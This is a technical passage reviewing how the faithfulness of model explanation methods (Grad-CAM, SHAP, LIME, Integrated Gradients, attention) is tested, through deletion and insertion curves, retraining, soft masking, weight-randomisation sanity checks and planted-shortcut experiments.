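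Few papers give enough detail to settle such questions. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work as its basis, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. In 135 of the papers, the maps were only illustrations. The missing details matter more in the other 40, which used the maps for measurements or as part of a larger system. The papers came from a few major conferences and one journal, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

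Comparisons of Grad-CAM with methods designed for transformers have had mixed results. One such method, attention rollout, combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how information flowed between patches. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with a version of rollout that also uses gradients, on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans. In all four transformers studied, the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the class probability faster than rollout's when deleted, and raised it faster when added to an empty image.

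*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for a network that combines convolutional layers with a transformer to outline foot ulcers. Grad-CAM placed 87.1 per cent of its map's total value on the wound, against 10.2 per cent for rollout. But rollout had the better faithfulness score, calculated as the insertion test result minus the deletion test result (−0.069 against −0.116 over 200 images). The difference is small, and both scores are negative. If both tests used the same filler, ranking the pixels at random would score about zero on average, so neither method seems to have identified the pixels that mattered most.

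Panboonyuen (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, examined Grad-CAM on convolutional networks and vision transformers that classify lung cancer in CT scans. According to the paper's summary, the maps for the convolutional networks often looked convincing but could be coarse or reflect misleading correlations in the data. The maps for the transformers were markedly less reliable, although the predictions were good. Panboonyuen attributes this to self-attention, which mixes information from distant parts of the image, so a token may no longer represent mainly its own patch. This explanation is plausible, but the choice of layer and gradients could also make the maps less reliable. Separating the two causes would require testing several versions of Grad-CAM on the same transformer.

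## Testing highlights by deleting or keeping what they mark

One way to test whether a highlight is faithful is to remove the marked words or pixels, or keep only those, and see how the model's score changes.

### The common measures

DeYoung and colleagues made two such measures standard for text with ERASER, a benchmark they published in 2020:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

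R is the set of the k highest-ranked units. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing important words should do damage. Sufficiency should be low, because the important words should preserve the score without the rest. (Some papers reverse the second measure so that higher is better.)

Both measures depend on k. Deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced for images in 2018, avoid choosing a single value. A deletion curve shows the score as the units disappear one after another, the highest-ranked first. An insertion curve starts from the reference input and restores the units in the same order. The usual summary is the average height of the curve, or the area under it:

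area = (1/M) × Σ (sₖ + sₖ₊₁)/2, for k from 0 to M − 1

Here M is the number of units and sₖ is the score after k steps. A good ranking gives a small deletion area and a large insertion area. These directions apply when the curve plots the score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, instead plot how often the predicted class changes, so for them a large deletion area is good.

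### One review, two rankings

The review "superb, never dull" shows how these measures can disagree. Two more invented scores, for "superb, never" and for "dull" alone, complete the list from the earlier examples:

| Words the classifier receives | Score |
|---|---|
| superb, never, dull | 0.95 |
| superb, never | 0.85 |
| superb, dull | 0.55 |
| never, dull | 0.80 |
| superb | 0.90 |
| never | 0.45 |
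| dull | 0.25 |
| none | 0.50 |

Ranking A orders the words by how much deleting each one lowers the score: "never" (0.40), "superb" (0.15), "dull" (0.10). Ranking B orders them by how far each word alone moves the score up or down from 0.50: "superb" (0.40), "dull" (0.25), "never" (0.05).

| Measure | Ranking A | Ranking B | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | A |
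| Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| Sufficiency, k = 1 (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.05 | B |
| Sufficiency, k = 2 (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.40 | A |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.66 | A |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.73 | B |

On sufficiency, B wins with one word and loses with two, because its second word turns "superb" into "superb, dull".

The choice of filler can also change the winner. Replacing "never" with words that fit the sentence lowers the score by only 0.05, as in the earlier example, instead of 0.40. If fitting replacements for "superb" leave an average score of 0.85, a drop of 0.10, B now wins on comprehensiveness at k = 1, even though the classifier and the rankings haven't changed.

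In real models, the result can depend on how many tokens are kept and how the others are removed. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept only the highlighted tokens and measured how often they preserved the prediction better than random tokens did. For GPT-2 on German texts, gradient-based highlights beat random tokens 54.5 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the tokens were kept, compared with 47.2 per cent for attention-based ones. When half the tokens were kept, attention-based highlights scored higher, at 66.6 per cent against 42.0 per cent. In a small test on English film reviews, GPT-2's attention-based highlights beat random tokens 59.8 per cent of the time when the other tokens were deleted, but only 12.9 per cent of the time when those tokens were replaced with an "unknown" token.

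### Using masking to test masking

No ranking can beat A on comprehensiveness at k = 1, because that measure is the drop in score when the top-ranked word is deleted, and A ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the score most. Huang and Chan make a similar point about Value Zeroing, which sets one token's internal representation to zero at a time and records the effect. They write that in theory it should be the upper bound in deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability.

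SHAP and LIME have no such guarantee. They condense the results from many masked copies into one number per unit, and those numbers can still predict the model's behaviour badly in a deletion test. But they have an advantage over Grad-CAM in this test because they are computed from masked inputs and Grad-CAM is not. If the test also uses the same filler as the explanation, both will reflect the same odd reactions to off-distribution inputs. Suppose a classifier treats broken grammar as a sign of a complaint. Deleting "the" from a positive review then lowers the score, so SHAP highlights "the". The deletion test confirms the highlight, but this agreement is little evidence of why the intact review got its label.

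Islam, Jahin and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing the Transparency of Explainable AI*, provide an example with images. They define fidelity as

|f(x) − f(x with the top 10% of pixels set to zero)|

and propose a method that combines masking on a grid with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Using ResNet-50 classifiers for five tasks, from brain tumours to potato leaf disease, they report the highest average fidelity for their own method. The significant gain in fidelity that they highlight is over gradient-based methods, while against perturbation-based methods they highlight gains on other criteria. A test biased towards masking would produce this pattern, but so would a real advantage of masking methods. The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so removing pixels that counted against the class can earn as much credit as removing pixels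 that supported it.

Conversely, Mihaila points out that a faithful highlight can get a low comprehensiveness score, because redundant pathways in a transformer may make up for the missing words.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the off-distribution problem. The tester removes the top-ranked units from all the training and test inputs, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on masked inputs, they are no longer off-distribution. If its accuracy falls further than when the tester removes random units instead, the highlighted units carried information that the rest of the input couldn't replace.

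The main objection to retraining is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose every positive review in a dataset contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and the original classifier relies only on "superb", so a faithful explanation marks "superb". When the tester removes that word from every review and retrains, the new classifier relies on "brilliant" and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation fails the test.

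The positions of the removed units can also reveal the label. If an explanation method marks the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, the new classifier can learn to separate the classes from the position of the gap alone. ROAR is therefore a better test of whether highlighted units are informative about a dataset's labels than of whether one finished model used them. It also can't test a single explanation, since each training run yields one accuracy figure for the whole dataset.

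In 2025, Zheng and colleagues proposed a compromise called F-Fidelity, which Basu and Chakraborty describe. It fine-tunes the existing model on masked inputs and then runs the deletion test on the adapted model. The adapted model should be closer to the original than one trained from scratch, but it still isn't the model that made the prediction. The method also requires a separate fine-tuning run for each dataset and access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model they can only query.

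### Soft masking and the number of words kept

Masking tokens at random also makes deletion less abrupt. In a test Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, a token's attribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is its probability of staying. A token with an attribution of 0.8 stays in about 80 per cent of the copies of the text. In the others, the program sets the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, to zero.

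The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after masking. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with nothing in common:

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. D_keep is the distance when tokens with high attributions tend to be kept, and D_remove is the distance when they tend to be removed. Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness. Higher scores are better for both.

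Huang and Chan found a flaw in this design. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the attributions, so a method that gives high values to everything keeps more of the text, and the model's output then usually changes less. They measured the effect with Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews. The table shows six of the eight methods in their test, including one that assigns random values and their own method, Grad-ELLM:

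| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random values | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random values ranked second on sufficiency, scoring much higher than four established methods in the table. They ranked in the middle on comprehensiveness, where this pattern hardly appears.

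Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the words, π. It raises each attribution to a power α, chosen so that

(1/M) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

For example, the attributions 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04 would keep 1.2 of four words on average. Raising them to the power α = 0.5 gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which keep two words on average and preserve the ranking. The test repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve. The correction equalises only the average number of words kept. If another method gave exactly half of each original value, its corrected attributions would be 0.69, 0.58, 0.44 and 0.28, so the two methods could still score differently unless someone first put their attributions on the same scale.

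With the correction, random values had the lowest average sufficiency for both of the main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The corrected comprehensiveness scores are less reassuring, because random values ranked first of nine methods for one model and second for the other on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. Huang and Chan observe that methods tend to beat random values only when π is above 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the models need the context or because the methods rank the wrong words highest.

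Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention in a way that resembles Grad-CAM, had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models. But its lead for one of them was only 0.520 to 0.517, and Huang and Chan had chosen the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model by its results on these same measures. When they fixed the attention weights at their original values, so that masking words couldn't shift attention to the remaining ones, Grad-ELLM fell behind six other methods for one of the two models.

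The study didn't test SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM, so it doesn't change how they rank, but it does cast doubt on comparisons that use the uncorrected measures. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) used these measures to compare eight methods, including LIME and SHAP, on a version of the language model XLM-RoBERTa trained to classify film reviews. DeepLIFT scored as the most faithful, particularly on the soft measures, but part of that lead could come from the number of words it kept. SHAP agreed best with words that people had marked, so the most plausible method was not the one with the best faithfulness scores.

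### Comparing highlights with random words

A raw sufficiency or comprehensiveness score doesn't show whether other words would have done as well. ICE therefore compares each highlight with random sets of tokens of the same size. Basu and Chakraborty first calculate how much of the prediction the highlighted tokens preserve:

retention = [f(R alone) − f(empty)] / [f(x) − f(empty)]

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, the highlighted words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and an empty text 0.50. Retention is the share of the full text's rise above the empty text that the highlighted words keep, here 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If this beats the retention of 46 out of 50 random sets of words, the highlight has a win rate of 92 per cent. Every random set leaves an equally damaged text, so damage alone can't produce a high win rate.

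ICE also repeats the test with a second masking method, which replaces the other tokens with stretches of text from different examples. This keeps the text at its natural length, and a filter removes words that obviously indicate a label. In the example, the replacements include "slow" and "familiar", and the win rate for the same highlight drops to 44 per cent.

The main experiments covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, on 500 examples from each of four English datasets. Each highlight consisted of the top 20 per cent of the tokens. The explanations came from attention weights and gradients, not from SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM. These are some of the win rates for attention:

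| Model and dataset | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews (IMDb) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, news topics (AG News) | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness depends on the masking method. The 44-point gap in the first row is an outlier; the median gap over the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset was 1.7 points. They recommend reporting both figures and trusting a result more when the two agree, as they do for Qwen on sentence pairs.

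With deletion, 18 of the 56 English win rates were below 50 per cent, or "anti-faithful" in the study's terms. Some highlights were clearly bad. For a review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradients of Llama 3.1 highlighted "a", which lost to every random set. But half of the 18 rates were between 45 and 50 per cent, and only two were below 40. ICE also counts ties as losses, so a randomly chosen one-word highlight in a five-word text would tie with a fifth of the random sets and win only 40 per cent of the time. A rate slightly below 50 per cent on very short texts is therefore weak evidence that a highlight is worse than chance.

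The results for GPT-2 need particular care because, with the standard prompts, it classified only 52 per cent of the short reviews and 31 per cent of the sentence pairs correctly, about as well as guessing. Attention's win rate for GPT-2 on the short reviews also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent.

Basu and Chakraborty tested LIME only in a supplementary experiment on BERT-base, an older and smaller model. On short film reviews, LIME had the best sufficiency score of four methods (0.617, where higher is better), but it beat random tokens by a statistically significant margin in only 11.4 per cent of cases. On long IMDb reviews, LIME scored 0.182 and never beat random tokens significantly, while plain gradients scored 0.519 and did so in 57.4 per cent of cases. LIME may do worse on long texts because it must estimate many more coefficients from its masked copies.

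Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether highlights that look right to people do better in the test. The e-SNLI dataset includes the words that people marked as reasons for each answer. For GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B, they measured the correlation between each highlight's overlap with those words and its win rate, using 351 to 493 examples per comparison. All six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

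This is direct evidence that overlap with human marks can't replace a faithfulness test on an individual prediction. The conclusion that faithfulness and plausibility are "orthogonal" in general goes further than the data support. The result comes from one dataset and two explanation methods, and a win rate based on 50 random sets is noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero. Even if the two measures were unrelated from one example to the next, one method could still be both more faithful and more plausible than another on average.

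### Agreement with human readers

Many comparisons of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM still count agreement with people as part of an explanation's quality. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) tested all three on five models, from the small TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge. Three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in 100 film reviews and 100 tweets. The agreement score depends on whether the explanation gives a word the same rank as the experts did.

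LIME's highlights matched the experts' most closely. On film reviews with DeBERTa-xlarge, LIME scored 0.97, against 0.66 for SHAP and 0.65 for Grad-CAM. On tweets, LIME scored 0.47 for BERT-base and 0.80 for BERT-large. As with the marked lines of code, the lower score could mean either that the model relied on other words or that LIME explained it badly.

Agreement makes up a quarter of the study's combined score. The other three parts are how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, how different the explanations for different classes are, and consistency. None of these three measures whether the model's score depends on the highlighted words. Consistency compares two copies of a model that started training from different random values, and measures whether their explanations differ most where their attention weights differ most. A method that displays attention weights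 scored 0.9999 for consistency on every model, because its explanations are the attention weights.

The combined scores for Grad-CAM also don't match the study's own formula. For DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, the four Grad-CAM results, including a strongly negative consistency score, average 0.25, but the published value is 0.70. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) again reports high scores for LIME. It leaves out Grad-CAM but uses the same models, datasets and four measures, so it is not independent support.

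Mihaila's benchmark, which used BERT-base, shows why agreement scores also need a random comparison. These are the F1 scores for overlap with human marks:

| Method | Film reviews | Ungrammatical sentences | Hateful or offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Grad-CAM (adapted to text) | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Random tokens | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

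Grad-CAM is the worst of the three established methods on film reviews and the best on the other two datasets. Each of these methods scores below randomly chosen tokens on at least one dataset, and on ungrammatical sentences random tokens beat every other baseline method. The last result is probably due to the set-up, because Mihaila marked each method's top 15 tokens for these sentences, and many of the sentences are so short that this would cover them completely. The random baseline didn't mark a fixed number of tokens.

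People don't always agree with one another either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators reached 0.84 for film reviews but 0.46 for hateful posts. A low score on the posts may therefore reflect disagreement among annotators about what makes a post hateful, as well as a difference between people and the model.

Agreement scores can still help in choosing a display that readers find easy to follow. A sudden drop in agreement is also a reason to look more closely, since the model may have picked up a shortcut. High agreement is less informative, because a method that marked emotional words in every review without using the classifier would probably agree well with people.

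### A model's own account of its reasons

Language models can also describe in words which features they relied on, but on financial classification tasks these descriptions can differ from SHAP values. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares the two for loan applications. It plots SHAP values against an applicant's debt-to-income ratio and the loan's risk grade, next to the models' own explanations of how these features matter.

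When a language model's explanation of its answer disagrees with the SHAP values, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. The explanation may repeat common knowledge about lending, for example that heavy debts make repayment less likely, whether or not the debts affected the answer. The SHAP values may reflect the model's odd reactions to masked records. The two can also differ because they measure different things. An explanation that cites income may describe applicants in general, while a SHAP value compares one applicant with a reference input.

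Agreement would also be weak evidence, since both accounts could reflect what usually matters in lending. A better test is to replace the feature named in the model's account with realistic values, rather than masking it, and see whether the model's answer changes.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* also compares the language models' SHAP values with those of LightGBM, a conventional classifier based on decision trees. The important features were similar, but a higher interest rate raised the chance of full repayment predicted by LightGBM and lowered the chance predicted by all three language models. Both explanations could still be faithful, because they describe different models.

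Basu and Chakraborty extended their method to the reasoning that language models write before an answer. One test corrupts parts of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. The other gives the model only the reasoning and checks whether it can recover the answer. For six models on classification tasks, they placed 87 per cent of cases in categories they call "Lucky Tokens" and "Random Guess". On mathematical problems, corrupting the reasoning often changed the answer, but the reasoning alone was often not enough to recover it. They describe this work as preliminary. The results also depend on how the text is masked and, as before, replacing text gave lower estimates than deleting it.

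## Testing highlights with randomised models and planted cues

Deletion tests compare a highlight with the model's behaviour, but nobody knows in advance what the model relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the model. They can randomise its learned weights and see whether the highlights change, or train it to rely on a known cue, such as a particular word or a watermark, and see whether the highlights mark that cue.

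### Scrambling the weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should differ from those of the trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the layer that produces the class scores and working down towards the image, and drew a new map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a photograph classifier. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest as trained. They ran the same tests on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

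Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as more of the network became random. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed at any stage, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray, and the Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually the same after every weight had become random, so it depended little on what the network had learned.

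Grad-CAM's result is less clear than this summary suggests. One of the measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM enlarges a small grid into a smooth map, and two smooth maps can easily resemble each other. Scrambling only the final layer also leaves the feature maps intact and just changes how Grad-CAM weights them.

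Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result too. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had become random, because the method multiplies gradients by the input. Four invented pixels show the effect, with a simple product of brightness and gradient:

| Brightness | Gradient, trained network | Product | Gradient, random network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
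| 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | −2 | −16 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

If the display ignores the signs, both maps are blank on the dark pixels and coloured on the bright ones. In the experiments, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once when it included the signs, but ignoring them still made the maps look related.

### Shuffling the labels

For their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until its predictions matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

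Plain gradients changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation changed somewhat, but it still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, so a reader could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

That last result doesn't prove that the method is faulty, because a faithful map of the memorising network might also mark the digit. To memorise the label of one particular zero, a network has to use something in the picture, and on a black background there is little to use except the strokes.

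### Why a pass proves little

Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule methods out. A map that stays the same whatever the network has learned can't help anyone find faults in that learning. But a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong things.

On 50 photographs, the average SSIM between a gradient map and random noise was 0.00027. In the extreme case, then, a program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise every time would seem highly sensitive to the weights. Grad-CAM is a more realistic example, since it coloured a strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had prevented from affecting the network's output.

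The 2018 study didn't test LIME or SHAP, but both calculate attributions from the model's scores, so their attributions should usually change when scrambling changes the scores. This makes the test easy to pass, but the test can't reveal the problems described earlier, such as strange reactions to masked inputs or a surrogate that fits badly. LIME's image displays could also mislead viewers, because the outlines of its patches would follow the bird even if the network were random.

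### When similar maps may both be right

Failing the test isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) recasts the weight test as a question about cause and effect:

Λ(x) = E[S | X = x, do(M = 1)] − E[S | X = x, do(M = 0)]

S is the map, X is the image, and M is 1 for the trained network and 0 for the random one. The term "do" means that the experimenter sets the network rather than observing which one produced the map. The difference Λ(x) is the effect of training on the map for image x. However, the task, such as recognising objects in ordinary photographs, shapes both the trained network and the images researchers test it on. This makes the task a confounder, a common cause that can distort the comparison.

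For example, suppose a trained network relies on the bird in a photograph of one bird against the sky. A random network may also react most strongly to the bird, because most of the edges are there. Faithful maps of the two networks would then look alike, and the test would wrongly fail the method that produced them.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) describe a revised test that uses images combining several objects or parts of objects. A trained network should respond more strongly to the object that belongs to the class, while a random one has no basis for doing so. They report that Guided Backpropagation passes this version.

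The objection shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on training for some pictures. But the doctor with the X-ray still can't tell a trained network from a random one by looking at the map. Adebayo and colleagues had described their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the original tests on networks that find and label several objects in a picture, and the result depended more on the network than on the explanation method. Guided Backpropagation responded to scrambling in EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLU steps, so the method reduces to the plain gradient there. In Faster R-CNN, an older network, scrambling produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps that kept SSIM high even when the marked area moved. The comparison relied partly on judging 15 detections by eye, but it is a good reason not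 to assume that a method that passes or fails on one network will do the same on another.

### The same tests on text

Text classifiers gave different results from image classifiers. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues trained BERT to classify short film reviews, then randomised its weights from the top layer down. The median similarity between Integrated Gradients' token scores before and after randomisation was close to zero. Training on shuffled labels also changed the highlights.

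They explain the difference by how the method treats words. In an image, the multiplication in the table above preserves the pattern of pixel brightness. A word, however, enters the network as a long list of numbers, and the program adds up the products for all of them to get one score per token. Positive and negative products largely cancel out, so little of the input's own pattern is left.

The multiplication affects some versions of SHAP too. Kokhlikyan and colleagues say that Gradient SHAP, which estimates attributions from gradients, has the same problem on images as Integrated Gradients. When they left out the multiplication, Gradient SHAP responded to scrambling. Their samples were small, with ten inputs for the averaged results. Cancelled products could also leave scores that are mostly noise, which would pass this test on text as well as on images.

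### Planting a token

Planted cues give a test a known right answer, which the randomisation tests lack. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) begins with a film review in which one gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of all tokens, LIME gave it the lowest and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. Nobody could tell which method was right without knowing how the classifier used the word.

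They therefore added artificial tokens to real texts and let those tokens decide the label:

| Rule | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | The text contains "#0" | The text contains "#1" |
| Token in context | "#0" and a third special token | "#1" and the third special token |
| Ordered pair | "#0" comes before "#1" | "#1" comes before "#0" |

The extra texts made each training set 20 per cent larger. For the two rules that need a pair of tokens, Bastings and colleagues also added only one token of the pair to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so one token alone wasn't a reliable cue.

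Next they checked that the models had learned the rules. Accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent on test texts that all followed a rule. Models trained only on the original texts got 50 per cent, so nothing else in the test texts indicated the label. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

The main measure was precision, the share of the planted tokens that appeared at the top of the ranking (the top one for a single token, the top two for a pair). The experiments used BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in sequence. The table averages the published results over three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments:

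| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

LIME did about equally well on both networks. It almost always found the token in single-token rules, but it found only about three quarters of the tokens in rules that needed two. On long film reviews classified by BERT, its precision for the context rule was 0.77, but a reader had to go down to rank 97 on average to find both tokens, so a list of the top five words would often have included only one of them.

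LIME's precision also depended on how the words were hidden. For the context rule in short reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.88 when an "unknown" token replaced the words, 0.62 with BERT's own mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the mask token did badly because, unlike the "unknown" token, it didn't appear when BERT was trained on the reviews. The classifier and the right answer were the same each time, so the differences support the worry about off-distribution inputs.

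The best method for BERT scores each token by the magnitude of its gradient vector, an approach other researchers had dismissed. Averaging the numbers in the vector instead lowered the precision for single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.41. Magnitude has no sign, so it can't show which label a token supports. The method also did much worse on the LSTM.

Integrated Gradients had passed the scrambling test on BERT, but here it missed around 40 per cent of the tokens in the two-token rules. So a method's highlights can depend on the model's weights without reliably showing what the model relies on.

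Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the experiment with planted tokens that always contradicted the original label. This addresses the objection that a planted token may not matter much when the rest of the review already supports the same label. But they didn't check whether a method would also highlight an odd-looking token in a model that ignores it. They also didn't test SHAP or Grad-CAM, and both networks they used are small by current standards.

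### Tags, stripes and blur in images

An experiment on images included that missing check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in the training images of only one class. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds.

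To verify that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network passed this check only if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of those images to the cue's class. For comparison, they trained normal networks in which this share was below 10 per cent for every cue and class.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The table gives the SSIM between each method's map and an ideal map that marks only the planted cue:

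| Method | Bone age, network uses tag | Bone age, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag | Bone age, network uses blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

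The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but also when it didn't. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal map when the network didn't use the tag than when it did. A bright mark on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it, unless the same method leaves the tag unmarked in a network that doesn't use it. None of the methods highlighted the blur well.

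SSIM is a crude way to compare heat maps, though. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied it to simple computer-drawn shapes. A perfect heat map scored 1.000 and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. In photographs and X-rays, random pictures have an SSIM close to zero, so the figures in the table are probably more meaningful than this example suggests, but small differences between them may not be meaningful.

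### Can people find a cue they don't expect?

Knowing about the tag in advance makes the task much easier, because the user can choose a picture that contains it and look at the right spot. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group, but not the other, about possible misleading cues. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

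Besides SmoothGrad, the study included two explanations that aren't highlights. TCAV measures how strongly a class responds to a concept, such as stripes, for which the user supplies example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, warning |
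|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A warning alone made people more cautious. Among participants who saw only predictions, the median rating of the normal model was 3 with a warning and 4 without. Both groups still gave the cue-reliant model a 4. SmoothGrad lowered that rating to 3, the middle of the scale, so the maps seem to have raised some doubts without leading people to reject the model. Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV's results rejected it, and TCAV works only if someone has thought of the concept to test.

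This result doesn't necessarily contradict the husky and wolf study, in which LIME's highlights helped students notice the snow. Snow is an easier cue, and some of those students had already suspected it. SmoothGrad's maps are also much grainier than LIME's patches. The 2022 study didn't test LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM, so it can't show how well people would have done with them.

The maps may contain more information than people can see. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't, then trained a separate classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their Integrated Gradients maps. They tested it on networks it hadn't been trained on. On one set of simple shapes, its accuracy was between 72 and 83 per cent, depending on the cue. On another set, it was at least 98 per cent, even for images that didn't contain the cue and belonged to unrelated classes.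 People could see no obvious sign of the cue in those maps.

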